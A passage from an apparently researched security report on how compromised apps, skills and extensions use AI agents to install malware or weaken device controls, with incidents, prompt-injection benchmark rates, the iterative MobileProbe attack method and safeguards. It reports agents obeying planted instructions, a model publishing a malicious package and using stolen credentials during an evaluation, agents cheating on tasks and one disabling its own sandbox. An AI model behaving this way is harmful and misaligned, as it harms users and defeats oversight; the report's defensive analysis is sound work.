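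The researchers applied this reasoning to 13 permission designs in ten agent systems, running some and reading the code of others. Five kept the user's restrictions, seven did not, and Codex had mixed results. In Codex, a saved approval for Python did not override the user's ban on a destructive command, but later Python commands ran outside the sandbox, where they could send a project file to another computer.

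Some permission systems fail even when the user answers every request honestly. When a user answered "always" to a request to delete one log file, the agent opencode allowed deletion commands in general, and that permission overrode an earlier ban on more dangerous deletions. The user had no reason to expect that the answer would lift the ban.

### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

The clearest remedy is to use rules that the agent and its helpers cannot write. Claude Code has managed rules that only an administrator controls. When Fei and colleagues placed the restriction there, the attack failed in all six runs. The same approach could protect the settings involved in Forever's tests, which were the choice of model server and the list of programs that start with the agent. A container whose policy the agent cannot change protects the sandbox in a similar way.

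On a company laptop, an administrator can set these rules centrally. Someone who uses a personal computer is usually also its administrator, and may run the agent with enough rights to edit even the protected files. Protecting a file therefore depends on giving the agent fewer rights than the computer's owner has, as well as on where the file is.

Blocking only the most obvious changes leaves gaps. Claude Code's existing behaviour lost one of the user's restrictions in more than half of 20,000 simulated runs. A filter that blocked the deletion of deny rules still lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of runs, because allowing a new folder or network address can also widen the sandbox. Fei and colleagues' repair evaluates each change by what every check would refuse afterwards. It preserved the restrictions in all their attack tests while still accepting legitimate changes.

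Restricting access to instruction files is harder because developers need to edit them. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that teams sign, review and version-control these files like source code, and that agents flag any changes. These measures would have exposed an unsigned file in Downloads, but they would be less effective against a compromised vendor that signs its own instructions.

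### Controls that protect the whole device

The evidence about device-level controls is more scattered, and none of the cases below measures how often an agent would disable a malware scanner or firewall when told to. The success rates for Codex and Claude Code don't measure this either, because those agents were changing files the user already owned.

The most direct evidence comes from phones. In the Android experiment by Qian and colleagues, agents both granted permissions and switched on a VPN, which can send a phone's traffic through someone else's server. Android's permission dialogs are designed on the assumption that whoever taps "allow" is the owner.

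Some protections on a Mac depend on information that the user's account can change. Levi's *clawhub supply chain attack* describes a malicious skill from ClawHub, a public collection of skills for OpenClaw. The skill removed the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files, and without that mark Gatekeeper doesn't ask the user before a program runs. Gatekeeper stayed on, so someone who checked the security settings afterwards would have seen nothing wrong.

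Other changes require administrator rights, which can stop an attacker who has only the user's rights. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered version of the Claude Code extension available to Cursor users for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. The extension gave the attacker a key for logging in remotely, but the key worked only if the computer accepted remote logins. According to Cursor, enabling remote logins requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows machines. On Macs, the malicious code also misread an error message and skipped the step of enabling them.

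The extension acted directly, without using an agent. An agent under the same account would have met the same barrier but might have been better at getting past it. It could have noticed the error and asked the user for an administrator password, which a user waiting for a task to finish might have typed in.

Microsoft Defender's tamper protection blocks other programs from turning off important protections such as real-time scanning, even if an attacker runs those programs with administrator rights. The owner can still turn tamper protection off by hand in the Windows Security app, unless an organisation manages the setting centrally.

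How well tamper protection works against an agent depends on how the agent operates the computer. If the agent runs commands, tamper protection should block it like any other program. If it clicks through menus, it could open Windows Security and turn tamper protection off with the same switch the owner would use. Windows would normally ask for administrator approval first, on a separate screen that ordinary programs can't click, but some owners have turned those prompts off. Central management is stronger because it leaves no local switch for the owner or the agent to use.

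Tamper protection also doesn't block every change that would help an attacker. The malicious Microsoft Store apps that Unit 42 found left Defender running and added exclusions to it. Tamper protection protects the exclusion list only on devices that an organisation manages in particular ways. On a home computer, an agent with administrator rights could probably add an exclusion while Defender still showed as on.

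## Has this happened outside research laboratories?

Attackers have used AI agents on real people's computers, and at least one agent has run real malware. But there is no public case of a compromised application causing harm by using an agent to install software or weaken a security control.

Each step of the attack has occurred somewhere, but that doesn't show that anyone has carried out the whole sequence unless a single case contains every step. Matsuoka, who classified the evidence for a broader kind of attack on agents, warns against combining cases as evidence of a complete attack. The table therefore judges each case separately.

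| Case | Was an application or component compromised? | Did it act through an agent? | Did the agent install software or weaken a control? | Was harm confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | No, it searched for files | Yes, mostly from the malware's own theft |
| Amazon Q extension | Yes | It was meant to | No, the order was to delete data | Not established |
| Cline, early 2026 | Yes, but after the agent acted | Yes, on the developers' side | Yes, a package | Yes, unwanted software on about 4,000 machines |
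| Trivy extension, February 2026 | Yes | It tried to | No, the order was to collect data | None found |
| OpenClaw skill with a password stealer | Yes, the skill was malicious | Partly | No, users ran the commands | Real malware, victims uncounted |
| Cursor session, April 2026 | None found | Yes | Yes | Yes, stolen data |
| Package worms, May and June 2026 | Yes | Through agents' configuration files | Not shown | Yes, but not traced to agents |
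| Cloned skills, August 2026 | Yes, the skills were malicious | Not shown | Not shown, the added code was for stealing credentials | Victims not counted |
| Planted Downloads file, October 2026 | Unknown | Yes | It tried to, but monitoring software stopped it | None |

### The Nx packages

Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, where they stayed for about four hours. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account, that the attackers had stolen a publishing token through a flaw in an automated process on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Unlike recent genuine versions, the malicious ones had no signed record of where they were built. The missing record helped the maintainers recognise the attack, but npm accepts packages without one.

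Some victims never chose to install Nx. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), says that Nx's extension for VS Code downloaded the latest package just to check its version number. Installing the package ran the attackers' script, so opening the editor that evening could be enough to run it. The advisory also lists agents among the less obvious ways the package might have been installed, but doesn't describe a case of an agent installing it.

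The script took GitHub and npm tokens itself. It then looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q on the victim's computer, started any it found in modes meant to skip approval prompts, and asked them to list files that might contain passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. These tools were designed as if only the user would start an agent and choose its mode, but a script running under the user's account could do both.

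Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measures how much the agents contributed. More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked publicly, and the security company collected data on over a thousand of these cases. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and was more likely to refuse because the attackers presented the search as authorised security testing. Its mode for skipping approvals also sometimes required approval. Gemini failed in almost a quarter of its runs because it could read only its working folder by default. In many other cases, an agent searched only Nx's own folder and found the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

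The agents' part of the theft succeeded in under a quarter of cases and yielded more than 20,000 files. Those files contained fewer than 100 valid secrets, compared with over 2,000 in the whole leak.

The attackers did far more damage with the tokens, which they used to make more than 6,700 private code repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. In one case described in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, a company's employee opened an editor with the Nx extension. The script stole the employee's GitHub token and tried to search for files through a local agent. Less than 72 hours later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 had used the stolen access to become an administrator of the company's Amazon cloud account. The group took files, shut down production servers and databases, and published the company's private code.

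Accounts differ on the agent's role. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, writes in a separate summary that a local AI tool helped the same malware find and steal GitHub and npm tokens. According to Google Cloud's step-by-step account, the malware stole the token and the agent only attempted a search. Wiz also attributes the theft to the script. The two detailed accounts are more convincing, and Mandiant itself doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

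The Nx attack is the best-documented case of a compromised component acting through AI agents, but the agents did not install anything or weaken a security control. The attack's script started them in modes that skipped approval prompts and used them to search for files. Because the script ran under the user's account, it could have searched for the files without an agent.

### The Trivy extension

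Six months later, attackers tried something similar with less success. Trivy, a program that checks software for known vulnerabilities, has a VS Code extension that developers could also get from OpenVSX, an independent marketplace. Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* traces the break-in to much the same mistake as at Nx, where an automated GitHub process ran outsiders' code with the project's own permissions. The attacker published malicious versions of the extension on 27 and 28 February 2026, and they were available for about 34 hours.

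The extension tried to start five agents (Claude, Codex, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and Kiro) with as few restrictions as possible. Version 1.8.12 contained about 2,000 words of instructions for the agents to collect credentials and send them out through every available channel. Version 1.8.13 instead instructed the agents to write a report and publish it in a repository under the victim's own GitHub account. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) confirms that both versions tried to use AI tools to gather and publish sensitive information, although the official US record, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353*, lists only version 1.8.12.

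Nx's script stole the most valuable secrets itself, whereas this extension seems to have relied on the agents to collect them. The extension would therefore be a clearer example of an app acting through an agent if anyone had shown that it worked. Robert reports that nobody has found a public repository like the one the second version was meant to create. grith's *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension* says there is no evidence that either version got any data out. grith sells a security tool for coding agents, so it had little reason to understate the damage.

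The missing repositories are fairly good evidence that the second version failed, but weaker evidence about the first, which could have sent data by email or a chat program. Nobody has published the number of installs, so it is also possible that hardly anyone had the extension.

The GitHub account behind the attack described itself as an autonomous agent, though grith cites researchers who saw signs of human oversight. The account also tried to manipulate Claude, which was reviewing proposed code changes in another project. It replaced Claude's instruction file with instructions to give a fake approval. Claude refused and posted a warning.

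Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes an earlier hijacking, in which a malicious change proposed on GitHub instructed Amazon Q's VS Code extension to wipe its users' files and cloud resources. The attacker did not need to install anything, because the agent could already delete files.

### Skills that told people what to install

In the attack described in AppleInsider's report on malicious OpenClaw skills, users themselves ran the command that led to malware being installed on their Macs, although the report opens by saying that agents are being used to install it. A widely downloaded skill was presented as an ordinary integration that needed an extra component. Users followed its links and ran the command, thinking it was part of the setup. The command fetched a script that installed a program for stealing passwords and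 login sessions. The script also removed the mark that leads macOS to check a downloaded file.

The attackers relied on people trusting the setup notes of a popular skill. An agent may have made this easier because, as AppleInsider points out, agents summarise instructions in a confident tone that discourages scrutiny. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how many victims there were or how many of them saw such a summary. In a malware report that AppleInsider reproduces, only eight of 64 security products recognised the file.

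TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) covers Zenity Labs' research on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to the copies to steal credentials. Zenity found dozens of dangerous variants and millions of installs, and one family of skills had 1.7 million downloads. These figures don't show how many people had credentials stolen, because one person can install a skill several times or never use it. An agent could also help steal credentials without installing software or weakening a security control, so such a theft might not be an example of the attack this report covers.

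Some evidence suggests that agents outside laboratories install packages that their skills mention. Aikido, a security company, found skills with instructions to run react-codeshift, an npm package that didn't exist because a language model had made up the name. The instruction had spread to 237 repositories, mostly through direct copies. An Aikido researcher registered the name before an attacker could. A package that nobody uses typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from automated scanners and copies of the registry, and then none. React-codeshift continued to get one to four a day. Aikido attributes these to agents following the skills, though a few could have come from people.

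### A password stealer in a Cursor session

The clearest case of an agent installing malware began with a misled user. Field Effect, which monitors its customers' computers for attacks, detected the password-stealing program AMOS Stealer on a Mac on 23 April 2026. The program arrived during a Cursor session that was running Claude Code.

Field Effect concludes that someone tricked the user into having the agent run the attacker's commands. The website that supplied the malware had already appeared in a campaign of fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code. It isn't clear whether the user copied the instructions into the session or asked the agent to follow the instructions on a page.

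The agent downloaded a file, cleared its attributes, made it executable and ran it. Clearing a file's attributes can remove the mark that identifies it as a download, so the agent probably weakened a security control for that file as well as installing it.

The malware then showed a fake macOS message asking for the user's password. It copied browser data, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and finished uploading them within two minutes of the first download. Afterwards, it used administrator rights to install a second program, disguised as part of macOS, that would keep running.

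All the malicious commands ran within the Cursor agent's session, and in that sense Field Effect is right that the agent executed them. But the model probably chose only the first few. The commands that copied files and installed the second program came from the malware's scripts. The user seems to have trusted a fake guide and later a fake password window.

This case has every element of the attack except a compromised application. A compromised app could have supplied the same instructions in an error message, as the code repository did in 0DIN's demonstration, and the agent might have acted the same way.

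### When the agent came first, or the model played no part

In the Cline incident, an attacker used an AI agent to help compromise an application. Cline is a coding assistant whose developers used an AI bot to sort problem reports on GitHub. According to a blog post by astral100, which draws on other published accounts, the attacker filed a report on 28 January 2026 whose title contained instructions to the bot. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the bot this way, and it installed a package from the attacker's repository. After several more steps, the attacker published a malicious package as an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 developers' machines without their consent.

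This case has nearly all four links, but in the wrong order and on different computers. The bot acted on text from a stranger before any app was compromised. On the developers' own machines, the update installed OpenClaw directly, without having to trick an agent there. The unwanted program was itself an agent with broad access, which the attacker might have been able to use later.

Two outbreaks of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026 used AI agents, possibly without a model making any decision. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma exploited configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, which gave the malware ways to keep running. The first outbreak compromised more than 170 packages. OpenAI confirmed that this outbreak reached two of its employees' devices and that the attackers stole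 a limited amount of credential material. But SC Media doesn't connect that theft to an agent's configuration, and the packages could run code without an agent.

The table leaves out cases in which the agent itself was the attacker. In one, also reported by SC Media, Claude Mythos 5 acted without direction from a compromised app. During an evaluation, it found setup instructions that named a nonexistent package. It published a malicious package on PyPI, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security scanner and exposed credentials, which the agent used to enter a security company's systems.

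### What Ox Security counted

Individual incidents can't show how common malicious instructions are. Ox Security, which sells software-security tools, examined 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, connectors and skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports how often each kind of attack appeared in the components that Ox flagged as suspicious.

| Type of flagged component | Prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions | Code that runs on installation or import |
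|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 22% | 16% |
| Skills | 26% | 0% |

These are percentages of the flagged components, not of everything that Ox scanned. To estimate how many connectors contain hostile instructions, one would have to multiply:

share of all connectors = share flagged × 0.22

Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the share of connectors that Ox flagged, so a user can't judge from the 22% figure how risky a typical connector is. If Ox had flagged 1% of connectors, for example, 22% of those would be 0.22% of all connectors. The 44% figure for skills that contained instructions for agents to send data out has the same limitation.

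Hostile text was fairly common among the flagged skills, but none had code that ran on installation. A scanner that looks only for such code would miss the attacks that Ox found in skills.

Ox also reports that 82% of connectors were malicious in the first version it saw, which only makes sense as a percentage of the connectors it flagged. The figure suggests that attackers more often publish a malicious connector from the start than take over a legitimate one, though Ox may have missed earlier versions. Publishing a malicious component only creates an opportunity for an attack, and the scan doesn't show whether any agent loaded these components or followed their instructions.

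### How much could go unnoticed?

No known case therefore completes the whole chain. This is limited reassurance, because there are good reasons to doubt that anyone would recognise such a case.

Field Effect found the Cursor infection because the agent downloaded and ran a file from an untrusted source. Much of the other activity resembled normal work, since coding agents often download scripts and read many files in quick succession. The agent also continued with harmless tasks while the malware ran, so harmless and malicious commands were mixed together in the record. This customer was paying a company to watch for attacks, but most people who run an agent at home have nobody doing that.

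Even with a complete record of an agent's commands, investigators can struggle to identify what prompted them. Help Net Security reports an analysis by Noma Security, another company in the field, which found that defenders can see when a skill loads and log what an agent sends to a connector and what comes back. But if the agent later deletes a file, they can only guess whether a particular line in the skill caused the deletion. An investigator could easily mistake an attack through an agent for an error by the model or a careless user.

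Victims of the Nx attack were unusually easy to count because the attackers put stolen data in public repositories with a recognisable name. Even so, when Wiz notified more than 50 major organisations that they were affected, the vast majority said they had not known. Wiz also thinks an unknown number of other users may have run the malware without having their data published. A compromised app that got an agent to add one scanner exclusion would leave much less evidence.

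A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the zero could hide. Suppose investigators have a probability d of recognising and publishing each completed attack, and that the attacks are independent. The chance that N attacks all remain unknown is

(1 − d)^N

If each completed attack had a 10% chance of being recognised and reported, there would be about a 12% chance that 20 attacks would all go unreported. If each had a 50% chance, the chance that five attacks would all go unreported would be about 3%. Nobody has measured how likely an attack is to be recognised and reported, but the absence of reports makes a large number of completed attacks unlikely only if investigators would recognise a reasonable share of them.

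Security companies supplied much of the evidence in these cases, and many of them sell protection for agents, so they have a reason to emphasise the agent's role. The reported cases mostly involve software developers' computers, and none involves a phone, where an ordinary app would gain the most from an agent.

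## How reliably do models refuse, and does asking the user help?

Model refusals have limited some real attacks. Claude, for example, refused some of the Nx malware's requests. Anyone whose agent reads text from a compromised app relies on the same behaviour. If the model complies, the attack may still fail because other software blocks the agent's action, or because the user rejects it at an approval prompt, a request to confirm an action before the agent performs it.

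Developers test two kinds of refusal separately. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model, covers both malicious use, where the person giving the orders wants something harmful, and resistance to prompt injection. Resistance to prompt injection matters more here because an instruction to install an extra component looks harmless, so a model that would never write malware for a criminal might still follow it.

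### The latest results

The best models now resist nearly all the prompt injections in some published tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a test by the security company Gray Swan. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involved coding, other tools and graphical interfaces. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. The earlier Opus 4.8 had a 5.5% success rate with 15 attempts.

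In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing its own comparisons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from public competitions and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did best on prompt injection, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

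| Model | Test | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 5 system card, July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Opus 5 system card | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Opus 5 system card | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 system card | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 system card | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker, December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker | 2.5% |
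| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 94.3% |

Protection therefore depends heavily on the model, and people who run an agent on a downloaded model may have much less of it. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's Nemotron came last on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favor.

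OpenAI instead reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the model's robustness as 97.13% against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection. About 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded, which looks close to the Gemini 4 results. But the attack success rate against Opus 5 was ten times as high with 15 attempts as with one, so a success rate means little unless the number of attempts is known.

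The tracker also measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Cheating is a separate weakness from prompt injection, but it could matter in a case like Cursor's, where the agent switched off its own sandbox because the sandbox was blocking it.

Results were much worse in 2025, when Lupinacci and colleagues tried to get 18 models to install and run malware (*The Dark Side of LLMs*). Direct injection worked on 17 of them (94.4%). All 18 complied when the same request came from another agent, so the models seem to have treated other agents as more trustworthy than text from an unknown source. That is a bad sign for systems in which one agent reads the compromised app and passes its findings to a second agent that can install software.

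Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 was considered unusually resistant. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts, and 63% with 100. Some competing models had rates as high as 92%.

### Why the rates can't be compared directly

A model's resistance to attacks can vary widely between settings, so a good result in one doesn't mean the problem is solved. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, with no added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. In a browser, the success rate was 80.41%, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures from April 2026.

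Results can improve quickly. In the same summary, a single attempt on computer use succeeded 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview, about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6.

Tests also count success differently. In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured which action a model chose next when shown a single screenshot. They used an image-editing model to add misleading text to 96 screenshots from ten popular phone apps, placing it where a user's review, comment or message would normally appear. If the model writing the text produced something that resembled an open command, it had to try again. This produced 1,111 altered screenshots, each paired with an ordinary user request, such as finding reviews that mention battery life. The attack succeeded if the tested model chose the attacker's action, such as tapping "Add to Cart".

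All five models tested were vulnerable. Attack success rates ranged from 23.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.2% against GPT-4o-mini. They varied more by app than by model, with averages from 20% on TikTok to 43% on Amazon. The models were older or fairly small, and a wrong tap on one screenshot may do no harm, since a real agent could notice its mistake on the next screen. However, each attack had only one chance to succeed.

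An agent may also pass a test because it never saw the attack. In a long task, one agent might open the page with the hostile text while another takes a different route, and a simple count would record the second as safe. In *Mobile Probe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when a security expert chose where to put the text in advance, three phone agents missed it in 12.0% to 22.9% of tasks. The weakest agent missed it most often because it was worse at navigating the phone, and this would have made it look safer.

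The choice of attacks matters most. A benchmark averages over many attacks, including weak ones, whereas an attacker can keep using whichever works best. This may partly explain why a single planted file worked on Codex more than 90% of the time in Forever Security's tests, even though leading models resist nearly all attacks in the Gray Swan tests. The tests also used different models, agent software and tasks, so neither result refutes the other.

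### When the attacker can practise

Developers of a malicious app can run the same agent their victims use and revise the attack until it works. Jin and colleagues' MobileProbe system automates this process.

MobileProbe first monitors the agent as it completes an ordinary task on a simulated Android phone. It then picks a page where the agent is about to make an important decision and an attacker could plausibly control some of the content. A language model writes several versions of the hostile text, and two checks discard versions that don't fit the page in wording or appearance. MobileProbe tries the remaining versions on the agent, rates each response on a four-point scale from "ignored" to "fully followed", and rewrites the most promising ones. It stops when an attack succeeds or after 15 rounds.

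The researchers prepared 83 attacks in 12 apps. In 44 of them, the attacker controlled only a message, post or similar text. The other 39 used a fake dialog inside a repackaged app, which is close to what a compromised application could do. Neither kind needed special Android permissions, although the researchers used privileged access to the simulated phones to insert the content and check the results.

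| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model for locating buttons | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text from earlier benchmarks | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| Text written once by a language model | 8.0% | 9.2% | 15.7% |
| MobileProbe, all attacks | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| MobileProbe, fake dialogs only | 88.9% | 95.7% | 92.3% |

AgentHazard, a 2025 benchmark that placed hostile third-party content in real Android apps, supplied the fixed text for the message attacks. That text worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro only 10.6% of the time, while MobileProbe's message attacks worked on the same model 81.8% of the time. The difference shows that an old benchmark can badly underestimate how often an attacker who adapts will succeed.

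Most of the difference came from repeated revision. Without it, MobileProbe's success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85.1% to 28.5%. The full system needed an average of 7.9 rounds, which an attacker could easily run.

The 85% figure seems to measure how often the search found a working attack, so a finished attack might succeed less often against a new user. The agent might take another route through the app, or the model might choose differently the second time. The fake-dialog test was also lenient to the attacker, because it counted a tap on "Accept" as success whatever might have followed. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also older than the Gemini 4 models in Gray Swan's tracker. These results therefore don't show that a current phone agent has an 85% chance of installing malware.

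Users may not notice that something is wrong, because an agent can still complete their task when an attack succeeds. Among tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro could complete without an attack, it still completed the task in 68.1% of successful attacks that weren't meant to disrupt it. The figure for the less capable GUI-Owl was 46.4%. A more capable agent may therefore make an attack harder to notice, because it is more likely to also do what the user asked.

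### What happens after many attempts

A small success rate can become a large one when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 2% per attempt, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

Real attempts aren't independent. The published results make it possible to compare this formula with what happened.

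| Model and test | Success of one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula predicted too much success every time, and the error was large after 100 or more attempts. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose the average rate is 2%. If every scenario has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt, 50 attempts succeed 64% of the time. But if the model always gives in to 2% of the scenarios and never to the rest, 50 attempts still succeed in only 2% of them. When p varies between scenarios,

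E[1 − (1 − p)^n] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[p])^n

where E stands for the average over the scenarios. Variation between scenarios can only lower the result below the simple prediction, so long as repeated attempts at the same scenario are independent of each other.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts also violates that last condition, but in the other direction. MobileProbe's later attempts used information from its earlier failures, so their chance of success presumably rose. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than the 64% in the example.

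A compromised app also doesn't get unlimited free attempts on one person. It may be able to add new text each time the agent opens it, but a model that recognises an attack can warn the user, who may then remove the app. Spreading the attempts across many users is safer for the attacker. If 10,000 people's agents each read the hostile text once, and the average chance of success is 0.2%, the expected number of successes is

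10,000 × 0.002 = 20

This average holds even if the outcomes for different users aren't independent. But the actual number could be far from 20. The users might all have the same agent reading the same words, so the text might fail for almost all of them or work for a large share.

Better models lower all these numbers, but there is no sign yet of a model that attackers can't fool. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. When the tracker launched, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

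### Screening outside the model

Developers can add software that checks what the model reads and what it is about to do. In Anthropic's "auto mode", one component looks for prompt injections in the content Claude receives, and a separate classifier model sorts actions into acceptable and risky before they run.

These safeguards clearly helped in browsers. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without them and in none of 129 scenarios with them. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards had cut the rate from 80.41% to 7.43%. Zero out of 129 is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

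Safeguards helped much less when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An agent that installs software by clicking through windows is closer to this test than to the browser test.

A classifier also has to let ordinary work continue. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Anthropic's action classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Those cases were mistakes by an eager agent rather than attacks, so the 17% is only a rough guide to how often the classifier would miss actions caused by a compromised app.

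*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) proposes a check for agents that click. It applies Hardy's idea to an agent that approves an action because it has misread the screen, whether through its own error, an altered screenshot or a change just before the click. A guard outside the agent separately compares the click target and the agent's stated reason for clicking with examples of risky actions chosen for that setting. It blocks the click if either looks dangerous.

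The two checks catch different problems. If the agent believes it is closing a window but the button is labeled "Install", the attack is visible in the image. If the button is labeled only "OK", the agent's reasoning may show that it is about to turn off a scanner. In the paper's tests, using both checks worked better than using either alone. However, it also causes more false alarms, because either check can stop the agent. If each wrongly stopped 2% of harmless clicks, and their errors were independent, together they would stop almost 4%.

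A guard that checked only the screenshot the agent used would approve the redirected tap in Qian and colleagues' attack, because the screen changes after the screenshot is taken. The guard would have to check the screen again right before the tap, leaving the attacker too little time to change it again.

Screening out attacks that look suspicious is less promising. Guo and colleagues found almost no correlation between how realistic an injected screenshot looked and whether it fooled the model (ρ = −0.03, where 0 means no relationship), so a filter that removed unrealistic screenshots would still miss many effective attacks.

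### What an approval prompt has to do

An approval prompt can stop an attack that has already fooled the model and passed the filters. For this to happen, the prompt has to appear before the harmful action, describe it accurately, and reach a user who reads it and says no. If a is the chance that the prompt appears, d the chance that it then describes the action accurately, and r the chance that the user then refuses, prompts stop a share

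S = a × d × r

of the attacks. If each of these were 90%, prompts would stop about 73%.

Confirmation prompts often fail to appear because designers have to decide in advance which actions need one, and both GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw allowed some dangerous file edits without one. In the redirected-tap attack, even a prompt before every tap might not help, because the user would see a request to approve a new note, which is what they wanted.

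An approval prompt can also describe the action wrongly or incompletely, as Cursor's dialog for installing connectors did. In 0DIN's demonstration, a prompt could have truthfully named the setup script without revealing what the script would download. Approval prompts give especially weak protection when the agent writes the explanation, because the text that fooled the agent can also supply a convincing reason to approve. Ordinary software should instead generate the description from the action itself, so that the user sees the program's name, its source and the permissions it will get.

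On a phone, the agent may answer a confirmation prompt itself, so the prompt doesn't ensure that the user has approved the action. Agents tend to accept requests that look routine, which is why the fake dialogs in MobileProbe worked so well. Agents also often accepted deletion confirmations in Qian and colleagues' test.

### How often people approve without checking

According to *Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of an agent's requests are legitimate, so even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, that user would approve 99.9%. The 93% rate therefore doesn't show that users approve prompts without reading them.

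The number shows why users find it hard to stay attentive. A user who approves request after request learns that the right answer is almost always yes, and a harmful request may look just like the others.

Many people eventually stop answering individual approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code auto-approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is a sensible way to catch a bad design decision, but it's poor protection against an installation that takes seconds and can't easily be undone.

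None of these figures measures r, the chance that a user refuses a harmful request. Even a high approval rate for ordinary requests doesn't show how often users would approve harmful ones. To measure r, researchers would have to mix harmless simulated attacks into people's normal work and count how many they approve.

### Why prompts are still worth having

The user knows what they wanted, which neither the model nor a filter can determine for certain. Someone who asked for a task list from last week's meeting notes has good reason to be surprised by a request to install a remote-control program. Even if the compromised app has influenced the agent's explanation, the user can still compare the request with what they remember asking for.

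There is also evidence that people respond to some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings shown to real users. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, about a quarter of Chrome's, and 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption certificate, which were often false alarms. These results are old, and a full-page browser warning is very different from a routine line in an agent's window.

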